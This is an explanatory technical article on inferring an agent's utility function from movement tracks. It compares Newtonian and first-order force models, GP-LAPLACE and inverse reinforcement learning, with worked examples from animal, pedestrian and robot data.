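# Inferring an agent's utility function from its trajectories: force models, inverse reinforcement learning and their limits

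## The problem: from observed movement to a hidden objective

Inferring an agent's utility function from its trajectories means working out what the agent is trying to achieve from a record of where it went. The agent may be an animal with a GPS collar, a taxi driver or a piece of software. The record contains positions and times, and sometimes actions, but not the objective. An observer therefore has to assume a rule by which objectives produce movement, and use it to infer the objective from the observed movement.

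Two families of methods assume different rules for how utility produces movement. Force models treat the agent as a particle pushed by the slope of its utility landscape. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats the agent as a planner, and the observer looks for a reward that would make the observed behaviour a good plan.

### What "it wants water" claims

An elephant in a dry savannah wears a collar that reports its position every hour. Over a few weeks, it passes several waterholes and lingers at some of them. It is natural to conclude that the elephant wants water, but this could be a weak or a strong claim mathematically.

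The weakest version is that the positions cluster near water. Ecologists have long drawn density maps from GPS data to show such patterns. Cobb, Markham and Roberts (2017), in *Learning from lions*, object that these maps show only where an animal is likely to be, not what drives it there. Saying that the elephant wants water means that the water helps explain the track, so the elephant would have gone elsewhere if the water had been elsewhere. Northern Botswana offers something close to a test of this, because many waterholes there last only part of the year. According to *Seasonal Variation in Home Range Sizes*, a study of collared elephants in the region, the animals travelled long distances as the dry season began and settled within 35 km of permanent water.

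An animal's track can follow water for reasons other than thirst. Wildebeest, zebra and gazelle have to drink regularly, and in the dry season of the western Serengeti they can do so in only a few places. *Landscape-level movement patterns by lions in western Serengeti* explains that lions can therefore confine their search for prey to small areas. A lion hunting around a pool could leave much the same track as an elephant that comes there to drink.

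### States, actions, reward and value

A trajectory, or track, is a list of positions with their times. Force models can be described with few other terms, but planning models require more, which come from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and computer scientists who infer preferences from behaviour both use this model.

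A *state* s is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For the elephant, that includes its location and should include the time since it last drank, which a collar does not record. An *action* a is something the agent can do in a state, such as walking north for an hour. The *transition probabilities* p(s′|s,a) give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s; a new fence or a flooded river changes them. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, which describes the agent's behaviour completely without referring to a purpose.

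Purpose enters with the *reward function* r(s,a), the immediate payoff of taking action a in state s. Later payoffs count for less than present ones: the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a payoff once for every step of delay. The *value function* V(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards if it acts well. It satisfies Bellman's equation,

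V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The equation splits the value of a state into the payoff now and the discounted value of wherever the best action leads.

A corridor of three cells, A, B and C, shows the difference between reward and value. There is a waterhole in C. At each step the elephant can stay where it is or walk to a neighbouring cell, and its moves always succeed. A step that begins in C brings a reward of 1, a step that begins anywhere else brings 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best plan is to walk to C and stay there. Starting from C, the elephant collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, so the value of C is 10. Starting from B, it collects nothing on the first step and then continues from C, so the value of B is 0.9 × 10 = 9. A is one step further away, so its value is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

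| | A | B | C (water) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

Cell B has no water and no reward, yet its value is nine tenths of C's because C is one step away. An elephant that starts in A always walks through B, so an observer who took each visit as a sign of reward would wrongly infer that B has one. In this model, "it wants water" is a claim about the reward row of the table, although the value row guides the elephant from step to step. Lowering γ to 0.5 changes the values of A, B and C to 0.5, 1 and 2, but the elephant still walks to C and stays. The observer therefore cannot tell from this track alone how patient the elephant is.

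### The forward problem and the inverse one

Filling in that table was a forward problem, which goes from an objective to behaviour. Forward problems of this kind have well-defined answers, since Bellman's equation has exactly one solution V, as Rawat and Rust note, and one action is usually best in each state. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns to collect reward by trial and error, as mapping a reward function to behaviour, and inverse reinforcement learning as mapping behaviour to a reward function.

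Inferring the reward from the track takes two steps. The first, estimating the policy from the track, is ordinary statistics. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) does it by counting. If the elephant has been in cell B 200 times and moved on to C 180 times, the estimated probability of that action is 0.9. As long as every state keeps recurring, the estimate converges on the true policy as the record grows, and similar counting gives the transition probabilities. The second step, inferring the reward from the policy, is harder because more data of the same kind do not help. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with anything the elephant might do.

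This second stage also requires an assumption about how well the agent pursues its reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. In the simplest model, the agent takes only the best actions, while the common alternatives let it take worse actions with lower probability. Suppose, for example, that the elephant turns back from B one time in ten. Under the simplest model it must be indifferent between turning back and going on, but under the alternatives it may prefer going on and have turned back by mistake.

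### A particle or a planner

The force models replace the reward with a utility function φ(x,t), a number for each place x and time t. Cobb and colleagues, who tried their method on GPS tracks of lions, assume that the agent always aims to maximise φ and obeys Newton's second law. The slope of φ acts as a force on the agent, so an agent of mass 1 has acceleration ẍ = ∇φ. If a waterhole is at x = 0 on a line and φ(x) = −x²/2, an elephant at x = 3 has an acceleration of −3 and one at x = −3 has an acceleration of +3, both towards the water.

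In this family, "it wants water" means that φ has a peak at the waterhole. At such a peak, which the literature calls an attractor, the Laplacian of φ (the sum of its second derivatives along the spatial axes) is negative; in the example it is −1. Physicists usually describe the same motion with a potential energy U that objects roll down. Here the agent climbs φ, and U = −φ, so a waterhole that attracts is a maximum of φ and a minimum of U.

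Reinforcement learning uses the word "potential" in another sense. A shaping potential h(s) assigns a number to each state. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′ doesn't change which policies are optimal. Shaping potentials are therefore one source of the ambiguity in inferred rewards, unlike a new hill in φ, which changes the track.

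φ is also different from a reward. The particle responds only to the slope of φ at its current position. If φ were the reward in the corridor, a particle at rest in A would stay there, because the reward is flat from A to B. To draw the elephant in from a distance, φ has to start rising far from the water, as the value function does. A force model is cruder than a planning model, but it needs less information. The method in *Identifying Sources and Sinks in the Presence of Multiple Agents* (2018) works in continuous space from trajectories alone, without knowledge of the environment. A planning model needs a set of states and actions, and usually the transition probabilities.

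The two families can sometimes account for the same observation. *African Elephants Adjust Speed in Response to Surface-Water Constraint on Foraging* reports that in the dry season herds walked faster when arriving at and leaving waterholes. The researchers read this as a sign that the elephants plan their movements to spend as little time as possible commuting between food and water. But a particle in a fixed potential well also moves fastest near the bottom, on the way in and on the way out. Unlike the elephants, which stop to drink, the particle would not come to rest there unless the model added friction or let φ change with time.

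### Origins

The inverse question is older than machine learning. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Kalman started from a control law, a rule that sets a system's controls from its current state, and looked for every performance index under which that law would be optimal. He gave a complete analysis only for a linear system with a linear control law, one control variable, measurable states and a quadratic cost. Control theorists still call the problem inverse optimal control. According to Cao and colleagues, economists took up related questions in the 1970s to determine utility functions from observations.

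Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for learning agents under the name inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offered two algorithms that require the whole policy and a third that needs only a finite set of trajectories. They recognized that any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions, and suggested picking the one that best separates the observed policy from other policies. They wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to give an artificial agent a reward function with which it could behave successfully. The force models come from separate work that treated moving agents as particles in a potential field.

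### What the inferred objective is for

How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the inferred reward. The least demanding use is to predict or imitate the agent in the setting where the observer watched it. Any reward will do for this if the behavioural model, applied to that reward, gives back the observed policy, since all such rewards lead to the same predictions. The all-zero reward fails this test because it allows the observed behaviour without favouring it. The method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) relies on this tolerance for ambiguity. It learns a task such as driving from an expert's demonstrations and performs nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

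A reward can fit the agent's observed movement and still mispredict what the agent will do in a changed setting. Suppose an observer of the corridor settles on a different reward, which gives 1 for each action on the elephant's usual route (walk from A to B, walk from B to C, stay in C) and 0 for anything else. It fits perfectly. Now a farmer puts a fence between B and C and opens a path from A round to the water. An elephant that wants water turns back from B and takes the path, because that plan is worth 8.1 to it and waiting at the fence is worth nothing. Under the observer's reward, the elephant should instead push against the fence for ever, because each push still counts as the usual action and the discounted total for pushing is 10, compared with 8.1 for going round.

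Economists call this difficulty the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy does, so a model of their old behaviour misleads. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation. Past data showed little about what a tax cut would do, so economists estimated car owners' preferences and simulated their choices under other tax rates. Such simulations depend on accurate estimates of preferences, although some predictions about changed settings are the same for every reward that fits the data.

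The third aim is to learn what the agent wants, whether or not anyone needs a prediction. Skalse and Abate write mainly with this aim in mind. It requires the inferred preferences to match the agent's own as closely as possible, and accurate prediction does not guarantee this, even across changed settings. A reward for standing near water might predict the movements of the Serengeti lions through many dry seasons, even as the pools shift, as long as the herds drink there too. It would still be wrong about what the lions want, and its predictions would fail at a new borehole that no herds visit.

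## The assumption that utility acts on an agent like a force

The Newtonian rule of Cobb and colleagues, ẍ = ∇φ, rests on four premises:

- Utility depends only on place and time.
- The agent tries to increase its utility at every moment.
- Utility shows itself as acceleration, and the agent's resistance to it, its "influence-mass", is 1.
- Nothing else accelerates the agent.

Cobb and colleagues state the first three, and describe the choice of Newtonian dynamics as a tacit assumption. The last follows from the equation, which has no other term. They tested the method on simulated agents that obeyed the same rule, apart from some random noise, so those tests could not show whether real animals obey it.

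### Utility as a function of place and time

If utility depends only on place and time, a waterhole is worth the same to an elephant whichever way it is walking and however recently it drank. Letting φ change with time helps a little, because φ can rise at the waterhole as the elephant gets thirsty. But an observer who pools the tracks of several elephants has to assume they all get thirsty at the same times.

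Pedestrian models only partly follow this premise. In *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, Helbing and Molnár treat walkers as particles under "social forces", which represent a person's inner motivation to move. A function φ(x,t) can express the pull of a shop window, which weakens as interest fades. However, in their simulations anything outside the walker's 200-degree field of view counts only half as much, so the force at a given spot depends on which way the person is heading. Such a force cannot be the slope of a function of place and time alone.

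People in the same place can also want different things. *Modeling and Inferring Human Intents and Latent Functional Objects for Trajectory Prediction* (Xie, Shu and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a bench, which attracts people who want to rest but repels them if it is freshly painted. In the paper's model of people in surveillance videos, each person chooses which force field to follow and can switch to another along the way.

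### Why a frictionless agent overshoots

The assumption that an agent always seeks higher utility conflicts with the assumption that utility produces acceleration. If utility around the waterhole at x = 0 is instead φ(x) = −½kx², where k > 0 sets how steeply it falls with distance, the Newtonian rule gives ẍ = −kx, the equation of a weight on a spring. An elephant that starts at rest at x₀ then follows x(t) = x₀cos(√k·t), swinging from one side of the waterhole to the other forever.

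This happens because the quantity E = ½v² − φ, where v is the velocity, is conserved. Its rate of change is v·v̇ − ∇φ·v, which is zero because v̇ = ∇φ. The elephant's speed therefore satisfies ½v² = φ(x) − φ(x₀). It moves fastest where its utility is highest, so it cannot stay there. With k = 1 and x₀ = 3, the elephant passes the water at a speed of 3. It spends only 22% of its time within 1 unit of the water and more than half its time over 2 units away. A density map of its positions would have peaks at the two turning points and a dip at the waterhole.

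Utility changes at the rate ∇φ·v, which is negative whenever the elephant is moving away from the water. An agent that sought higher utility at every moment would not do this. The Newtonian rule guarantees something much weaker: in a fixed landscape, an agent that starts at rest never falls below the utility it started with, because ½v² cannot be negative. (Newton's law can also describe the best plan for a whole path, but such a plan maximises something other than φ at each moment.)

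### Friction and the first-order rule

Friction removes the conflict. Brillinger, Stewart and Littnan (2008), in *Three months journeying of a Hawaiian monk seal*, begin with a particle that has a potential energy H, which is U in the notation used here, and a friction coefficient β:

v̇ = −βv − β∇H.

Since H = −φ, this is the same as v̇ = β(∇φ − v). The velocity no longer builds up without limit on a slope. It moves towards ∇φ, and it does so faster when β is larger. Solving the equation shows that the velocity at any moment is a weighted average of the slopes the agent has recently crossed, with weights that fade over a time of about 1/β. Brillinger (2008), in *The 2005 Neyman Lecture*, calls 1/β the relaxation time. When it is very short, only the present slope counts, and the equation becomes

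ẋ = ∇φ.

This is the first-order rule, and it depends on β multiplying both the force and the velocity. If β multiplied only the velocity, the agent's velocity under strong friction would be ∇φ/β, so the agent would barely move.

Under the first-order rule, utility changes at the rate ∇φ·ẋ = |∇φ|², which is never negative. The agent climbs by the steepest route and stops at the top. This matches how Cobb and colleagues describe their agent's behavior, while the Newtonian rule does not. But an agent without momentum can turn instantly, and it stays at the first peak it reaches, even if a higher one is close by.

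In the waterhole example, φ = −½kx², so the equation with friction becomes ẍ + βẋ + βkx = 0. The elephant overshoots the waterhole only if β is less than 4k. At β = 100k, its final approach is within about 1% of the first-order path, x(t) = x₀exp(−kt).

The two rules also give φ different units. If distances are in metres and times in seconds, φ is in m²/s² under the Newtonian rule and in m²/s under the first-order rule. An observer therefore can't compare the heights of peaks inferred under different rules.

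### Noise and the long-run density

Real animals leave waterholes and come back. Brillinger and colleagues allow for this in two ways: they give their seal two points of attraction, each for its own period, and they add random movement. The equation with noise is

dx = ∇φ dt + σ dB,

where B is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random jitter, and σ sets its strength. If φ does not change with time, the positions may settle into a long-run density π(x), which gives the share of time that the animal spends around each place. (This π has nothing to do with a policy.)

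The density follows from balancing two flows. The slope of φ carries the animal uphill, which gives a flow of π∇φ. Noise spreads it from places it visits often to places it visits rarely, which gives a flow of ½σ²∇π in the opposite direction. In the long run the two cancel, so π∇φ = ½σ²∇π. Dividing by π gives ∇log π = 2∇φ/σ², and therefore

π(x) = c·exp(2φ(x)/σ²) = c·exp(−2H(x)/σ²),

where c makes the density add up to 1. Turned round, the formula gives φ(x) = ½σ² log π(x) plus a constant. If an elephant spends twice as much time on a hectare at one waterhole as on a hectare at another, the first has a higher utility by ½σ² log 2, or about 0.35σ².

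The unknown constant is harmless because only differences in φ affect movement, but the noise scale σ matters more. For φ = −½kx², the long-run density is a bell curve with variance σ²/(2k), so doubling both k and σ² leaves it unchanged. An observer with only a density map can't tell a strong pull with a lot of noise from a weak pull with little noise. Estimating σ requires positions recorded close together in time, which show how much the animal jitters.

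Under the first-order rule with noise, taking the logarithm of the density maps that Cobb and colleagues objected to turns them into utility maps. The link also appeals to ecologists because it lets them derive an animal's long-run distribution explicitly from how it moves, which was the aim of *The Langevin diffusion as a continuous-time model of animal movement* (2018).

The same density can arise when the animal has momentum. *Multiscale modelling of animal movement with persistent dynamics* (Michelot, 2024) uses a second-order model with friction and noise, scaled so that the long-run density of positions is the same for any amount of friction. Dupont, McClintock and colleagues (2026) apply this model to narwhals in *Inferring resource selection and utilization distributions*, and note that in the long run the animal's velocity has the same distribution everywhere, so it carries no information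 about which habitats the animal prefers. The elephant herds that walked faster near waterholes don't fit this model, at least if its parameters stay fixed.

Reading utility from density also fails if animals move faster in some places for reasons unrelated to preference. In *A Spatially-Varying Stochastic Differential Equation Model for Animal Movement*, Russell, Hanks and colleagues (2017) recorded the positions of 32 carpenter ants every second for an hour in a nest with four chambers. The ants moved quickly through the two central chambers, some in one direction and some in the other. If nothing in a nest attracted the ants but they moved twice as fast in one chamber, they would spend half as much time per unit area there as elsewhere, and the density formula would wrongly assign that chamber a lower utility.

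Local speed mattered a good deal in this nest. The full model, with a potential and a separate map of speeds, predicted each ant's next position with an average error of 0.09 mm. Flattening the potential raised the error to 0.11 mm, and flattening the speed map raised it to 0.64 mm. The fitted potential also pushed ants away from the side walls, as would happen if the ants simply turned when they reached a wall. A wall changes an ant's velocity whether or not the ant dislikes walls, so the premise that only utility accelerates the agent fails here too.

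### One track with two opposite readings

The choice between the two rules can reverse the conclusion. Suppose an animal approaches a place at x = 0 and slows as it gets closer, with its position given by x(t) = exp(−t). Its velocity is −exp(−t), which equals −x, and its acceleration is exp(−t), which equals +x.

| Rule | Slope of φ | Inferred φ | Laplacian | Place at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
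| First-order, ẋ = ∇φ | −x | −½x² | −1 | attractor |
| Newtonian, ẍ = ∇φ | +x | +½x² | +1 | repeller |

When an animal slows down as it approaches its goal, its acceleration points away from the goal. An observer who infers desire from the direction of acceleration therefore concludes that the animal is avoiding the place where it stops.

In *Visual guidance of honeybees approaching a vertical landing surface*, Goyal, Baird and colleagues (2023) filmed honeybees flying to a sugar feeder behind a hole in an upright disc. On average, the bees' speed fell in proportion to their distance from the disc, which gives an exponential track. Individual bees held the ratio of speed to distance steady for a stretch, then switched to a different ratio. At a typical ratio of 3 per second, a bee 30 cm away flies at 90 cm/s and brakes at 2.7 m/s². The first-order rule infers the force from the bee's velocity,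 which makes the feeder an attractor, while the Newtonian rule infers it from the bee's acceleration, which makes the feeder a repeller as long as the ratio stays constant.

Even under the first-order rule, the inferred utility depends partly on how the bees use their eyes to control a landing, so it doesn't measure how much they want sugar. The feeder was the same with every disc, but the ratio was higher when the disc was plain grey or had horizontal stripes than when it had rings, and a higher ratio means a steeper φ.

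The reversal also occurs on tracks that aren't exponential. If an agent follows ẋ = ∇φ in a fixed landscape, differentiating both sides with respect to time gives ẍ = ∇(½|∇φ|²). An observer who assumes the Newtonian rule therefore infers the utility ½|∇φ|², which is half the square of the agent's speed. This is zero at a peak of φ, where the agent stops, and positive on the slopes around it, so every ordinary peak of the true utility becomes a trough in the inferred one.

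If friction is added to the Newtonian rule, so that ẍ = ∇φ − βẋ, the track x = exp(−t) implies φ = ½(1 − β)x², which changes sign at β = 1. The point x = 0 is a repeller if β is below 1 and an attractor if β is above 1. If β is exactly 1, φ is constant and the animal is coasting to a halt. All three cases fit the track equally well.

Observing more tracks helps distinguish the two rules, because the Newtonian rule produces some tracks only when the starting speed is exactly right. On the landscape φ = +½x², a Newtonian particle heading for x = 0 comes to rest there only if its speed exactly equals its distance from 0. A slower particle turns back, and a faster one passes through. Under the first-order rule with φ = −½x², the particle comes to rest at 0 from any starting point. An observer can therefore compare several agents that pass through the same place at the same stage of the landscape's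 changes. Apart from noise, their velocities must be the same under the first-order rule, while under the Newtonian rule their velocities can differ but their accelerations must be the same.

Friction is harder to estimate when the positions are far apart in time. In *A Lattice and Random Intermediate Point Sampling Design for Animal Movement*, Eisenhauer and Hanks (2019) consider a landscape with a single attractor. The long-run spread of positions and velocities gives two equations for three unknowns: friction, noise and strength of attraction. They recommend recording extra positions at random times between the regular ones, so that some are close together.

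The Newtonian rule can still place attractors sensibly, because an animal that leaves a waterhole and returns must accelerate back towards the water to turn round. But any animal that stays within a bounded range accelerates inwards on average. Its position x and velocity v are both bounded, so x·v is too. The rate of change of x·v, which is v² + x·ẍ, therefore averages zero over a long record, and the average of x·ẍ must be minus the average of v². This holds whatever the animal wants and whichever fixed point the observer measures x from, so the inward acceleration makes the whole range look attractive without picking out a particular waterhole.

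### Animals, pedestrians and robots

For animals, the choice of rule depends on how long velocity persists compared with the time between recorded positions. Dupont and colleagues estimate that the correlation between a narwhal's current and earlier velocity falls by about 95% in 16 minutes. Their positions were 15 minutes apart on average, with some gaps of only seconds, so they had reason to keep momentum in the model. In the ant nest, the correlation between one ant's velocity in one second and the next was 0.81. Michelot notes that the first-order rule with noise has no such persistence and implies infinite speed, which makes it unrealistic over short times.

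The first-order rule is more reasonable over long gaps. Cobb and colleagues used 200 positions of a lion over 11 days and 16 hours, about one every 84 minutes. If a lion keeps its velocity for only a few minutes, the differences between successive average velocities mostly reflect where it decided to go next and are poor evidence of any force acting on its body at the time. The follow-up, *Identifying Sources and Sinks in the Presence of Multiple Agents*, keeps the Newtonian rule as its main assumption but allows velocity in place of acceleration. It uses velocity for its real data, which come from seabirds flying home to their colony.

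Pedestrians can stop within a step or two, and models of them have friction built in. In Helbing and Molnár's model, a walker's velocity approaches a desired velocity over a relaxation time τ of half a second. This is the equation v̇ = β(∇φ − v) again, with β = 1/τ and ∇φ equal to the desired velocity. The model then adds forces from other people and from walls. Energy is not conserved, and researchers in this field do not think it should be. *Self-Organization Phenomena in Pedestrian Crowds* criticises an earlier fluid model for assuming that pedestrians conserve energy and momentum when they interact. *Computer Simulations of Pedestrian Dynamics and Trail Formation* adds that walkers produce their own forces in response to information, and that these forces do not come in equal and opposite pairs.

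Friction alone does not always stop a walker in the right place. In *On Oscillations in the Social Force Model*, Kretz (2015) considers a pedestrian who has to stop at a point but whose desired speed stays constant until then. With a desired speed of 1.5 m/s and τ = 0.4 s, the pedestrian overshoots by 18 cm, turns round and overshoots again. The swings shrink below 1 cm after about two seconds but never end because, unlike in the bowl-shaped example, the slope of φ does not flatten out near the goal. Kretz notes that real people plan ahead and reduce their desired speed before they arrive.

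Kretz finds that a pedestrian approaching someone who is standing still does not oscillate if 4v₀τ ≤ B, where v₀ is the desired speed and B is the distance over which the repulsion fades. This is the earlier condition β ≥ 4k, with β = 1/τ and k = v₀/B. Kretz could check two published sets of parameters in full, and both violate it.

Other modellers remove some or all of the inertia. *Gradient Navigation Model for Pedestrian Dynamics* (Dietrich and Köster, 2014) lets gradients change the direction of the velocity directly, which avoids these oscillations. The equations in *Collective patterns of pedestrians interacting with attractions* (2017) show that direction follows the gradient at once in this model, while speed still takes time to adjust. Xie and colleagues go further and assume that people speed up and slow down in a negligibly short time and always move along the force. That is a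 fair approximation for someone crossing a public square, which takes far longer than half a second.

A robot's rule of motion depends on its design. Engineers have long used potential fields to plan robots' paths. If the software sets a wheeled robot's velocity equal to the slope of such a field and the motors respond quickly, the robot follows the first-order rule. A spacecraft whose thrusters produce a force equal to the slope comes much closer to the Newtonian rule, because space has almost no friction. It would swing past its target, like the elephant, unless engineers added damping to the controls.

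## Estimating a utility map from tracks

Depending on the rule of motion, an animal's velocity or acceleration gives the slope of φ at one place and time. A collar records only positions, with some error, so the velocity or acceleration has to be estimated. A map of φ also needs slopes at places that no animal crossed. *Identifying Sources and Sinks in the Presence of Multiple Agents* (Cobb, Everett and colleagues, 2018) handles both problems with Gaussian processes. Its method, GP-LAPLACE, builds on the one that Cobb and colleagues tried on lions. Other researchers choose a formula for φ in advance and fit its parameters to the tracks.

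### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the values of an unknown function at any set of points as jointly normal, with covariances that depend on where the points are. GP-LAPLACE uses the squared exponential kernel, which for an animal's east–west position at times t and t′ is

k(t,t′) = h² exp(−(t − t′)²/2λ²).

The amplitude h sets how far the animal tends to be from its average position, and the length scale λ sets how quickly its position changes.

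Suppose h is 1 km, λ is 2 hours, and an accurate reading puts an elephant 1 km east of its average position at noon. Its expected position at 2 pm is exp(−½) = 0.61 km east, with a standard deviation of 0.80 km. By midnight the reading has almost no influence, so the expected position is back at the average and the standard deviation is 1 km again.

With many readings y, the expected position at a new time t* is k*ᵀ(K + ε²I)⁻¹y, where K contains the covariances between positions at the reading times, k* contains their covariances with the position at t*, and ε is the size of the measurement error. The variance is k(t*,t*) − k*ᵀ(K + ε²I)⁻¹k*, which is small close to the readings and large far from them.

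The derivative of a Gaussian process is also normally distributed, because it is a limit of differences between normal quantities. Differentiating the kernel therefore gives an expected velocity and acceleration at each moment, each with its own uncertainty. Estimating them by subtracting successive readings works badly when the readings are close together. If readings a time Δ apart have independent errors of size ε, the error is √2 ε/Δ in a velocity and √6 ε/Δ² in an acceleration. A gap ten times shorter makes the error in the acceleration a hundred times larger. A Gaussian process limits these errors by using many readings at once.

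### From tracks to attractors

GP-LAPLACE first fits a smooth curve to each track, with one Gaussian process for the east–west position and another for the north–south position. The curves give an acceleration at the time of each reading, or a velocity if the observer prefers the first-order rule.

Another pair of Gaussian processes then models the accelerations from all the tracks as a function of place and time. This gives a vector field V(x,t), with an expected acceleration and an uncertainty at every place and time. Under the Newtonian rule, V is proportional to ∇φ. Pooling the tracks assumes that all the animals share one φ and do not affect each other.

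The method loses some of the uncertainty between the two stages. Cobb and colleagues left carrying GPS error through to the final map for future work. The 2018 equations also treat the inferred accelerations as data, with no term for how uncertain each one is.

The next step is to calculate the divergence of the field,

∇·V = ∂Vₓ/∂x + ∂Vᵧ/∂y,

which is proportional to the Laplacian of φ if V is proportional to ∇φ. Around a waterhole with φ = −½k(x² + y²), the field is V = (−kx, −ky) and its divergence is −2k. The divergence is negative because the arrows point inwards.

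Cobb, Everett and colleagues interpret this sign in two opposite ways. When they introduce the Laplacian, they say that positive values mark attractive regions, which would be correct for U. Later they treat negative values as attractors, which is correct for φ, and their results follow this second interpretation.

A negative Laplacian does not prove there is a peak, since a slope that flattens as it rises also has one. Positive values can mislead too. If φ is a hill with the profile exp(−r²/2s²), where r is the distance from the top and s is the hill's width, its Laplacian is (r²/s⁴ − 2/s²)φ, which is negative out to r = √2 s and positive beyond. A map of the Laplacian therefore shows a ring of apparent repulsion around the attractor, although φ rises towards the attractor everywhere.

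Finally, GP-LAPLACE scores each place by how much the tracks have changed the estimate of its Laplacian. Before any data, the Laplacian has mean 0 and some standard deviation s₀, which depends on the amplitude and length scale of the kernels. Afterwards it has mean m and standard deviation s₁. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is

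D = ½ [ s₀²/s₁² + m²/s₁² − 1 + ln(s₁²/s₀²) ].

Both papers print the last term as ln(s₁/s₀), without the squares, which would make the scores slightly too high where there are many readings. They then give D the sign of m, so attractors have large negative scores.

This score mixes the strength of an attractor with the amount of data about it. If s₀ = 1, a strong attractor with few readings nearby might have m = −2 and s₁ = 0.5, for a score of −8.8. An almost flat place that animals cross constantly might have m = −0.1 and s₁ = 0.1, for a score of −47.7. The flat place looks far more significant, even though its Laplacian is only one standard deviation from zero. The score therefore depends partly on where the animals spend their time, which a density map also shows.

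### Tests on simulated agents

Cobb, Everett and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents whose true φ they knew. φ had two Gaussian hills, which either stayed fixed, grew wider and narrower over time ("varying strength") or moved around ("rotating"). The agents started at rest at random positions and obeyed the Newtonian rule exactly for 200 time-steps. The researchers measured the mean squared error of the inferred Laplacian and averaged it over ten random sets of starting positions.

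For comparison, they fitted a baseline in which each component of the slope is a cubic polynomial in x and y.

| Attractors | Method | 4 agents | 8 agents | 12 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | GP-LAPLACE | 6.38 | 2.20 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Stationary | Cubic | 8.27 | 8.22 | 8.02 | 7.99 |
| Varying strength | GP-LAPLACE | 62.37 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Varying strength | Cubic | 23.59 | 19.15 | 17.67 | 19.19 |
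| Rotating | GP-LAPLACE | 13.72 | 2.05 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Rotating | Cubic | 10.75 | 8.00 | 6.73 | 6.69 |

GP-LAPLACE was much more accurate than the baseline with eight or more agents, but with four it was less accurate on both kinds of changing attractor. Its error of 62.37 had a standard deviation of 99.9 across the ten starts, so a few very bad runs probably account for most of the average. The paper also shows one run where the method follows the rotating attractors closely with only four agents, but the table suggests an observer could not count on this.

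The baseline was easy to beat. It has no time variable, so it cannot follow attractors that change, and its cubic slope fits two separate hills poorly even when they stay still, often merging them into one. A fixed φ made of two Gaussian hills would have been a harder competitor in the stationary test, because it has the same form as the true utility function. The agents' motion was also free of noise, unlike that of real animals. The tests can be repeated with the *GP-LAPLACE* code that Cobb, Everett and colleagues published, which takes at most 20 minutes for each kind of attractor.

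### One lion and eight shearwaters

The lion lived in the Bubye Valley Conservancy in southern Zimbabwe. Earlier research elsewhere in the country had used known waterhole locations to show that waterholes attract lions. Cobb and colleagues asked whether they could find the important waterholes from 200 GPS readings, without giving the model any waterhole locations. The signed score, averaged over the whole record, had low points near two waterholes, and the researchers concluded that these may attract the lion.

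They compared the map and the waterholes by eye and did not calculate how often a random spot in the 15 km square would have been as close to an inferred attractor as the waterholes were. The two waterholes were also the places the lion visited most, so a density map would probably have picked them out too. With only one lion, the model had data from only one place at a time, and in the simulations the method could be unreliable even with four agents.

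The seabird data came from an earlier navigation experiment, in which researchers deprived some Scopoli's shearwaters of particular senses and released the birds in the northern Mediterranean, 400 km from their colony near Corsica. Cobb, Everett and colleagues compared four control birds with four that could not smell. The control birds mostly flew straight home, and their utility map showed repulsion around the release point for the first few hours and attraction around the colony towards the end. The birds that could not smell flew north to the French coast and then navigated by the coastline, and their map showed the coast as an attractor.

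The bird maps show the divergence of velocities, which is a sensible choice for birds flying steadily home. But the simulations used accelerations, so they did not test the version of the method that produced these maps. The two versions can give opposite signs for the same place.

The repulsion at the release point comes from the design of the experiment. The birds flew outwards from that spot because people had carried them there, and they would presumably have flown outwards from any other spot too. A velocity field that spreads out from a point has positive divergence whether or not the birds dislike the point.

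All eight birds presumably wanted to return to the colony, but the inferred utility maps differ because half of the birds could not navigate by smell. Those birds probably used the coast to find their way, as the original experimenters suggested. φ does not represent what an animal knows separately from what it wants, so a difference in knowledge appears on the map as a difference in wants.

As with the lion, the evidence for the maps is visual. The colony and the coast are in the expected places, but the researchers did not use φ to predict the flight of a bird they had left out of the fit.

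### Fields that no utility can produce

GP-LAPLACE fits the two components of V with separate kernels, so V need not be the gradient of any φ. If V = ∇φ, then ∂Vᵧ/∂x and ∂Vₓ/∂y both equal ∂²φ/∂x∂y, so their difference, the curl of V, is zero.

The field V = (−x − 2y, 2x − y) breaks this condition. Its arrows spiral inwards anticlockwise, with a divergence of −2 and a curl of 4. If an agent walked anticlockwise in a circle around the centre, the field would always push it partly forwards. If the field were the slope of φ, the agent's utility would rise all the way round and still have to return to its starting value, which is impossible. GP-LAPLACE would still find the same attractor as for V = (−x, −y), because the divergence is the same.

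Both papers give the formula for the curl, but neither reports the curl of the fields fitted to the lion and bird tracks. A curl clearly different from zero would have been evidence that no utility function of place and time could explain the tracks.

An observer who is willing to assume that φ exists can build the assumption into the kernel. The trick is to put a Gaussian process on φ itself and differentiate it. Up to a constant factor, the covariance of the slopes at x and x′ is then

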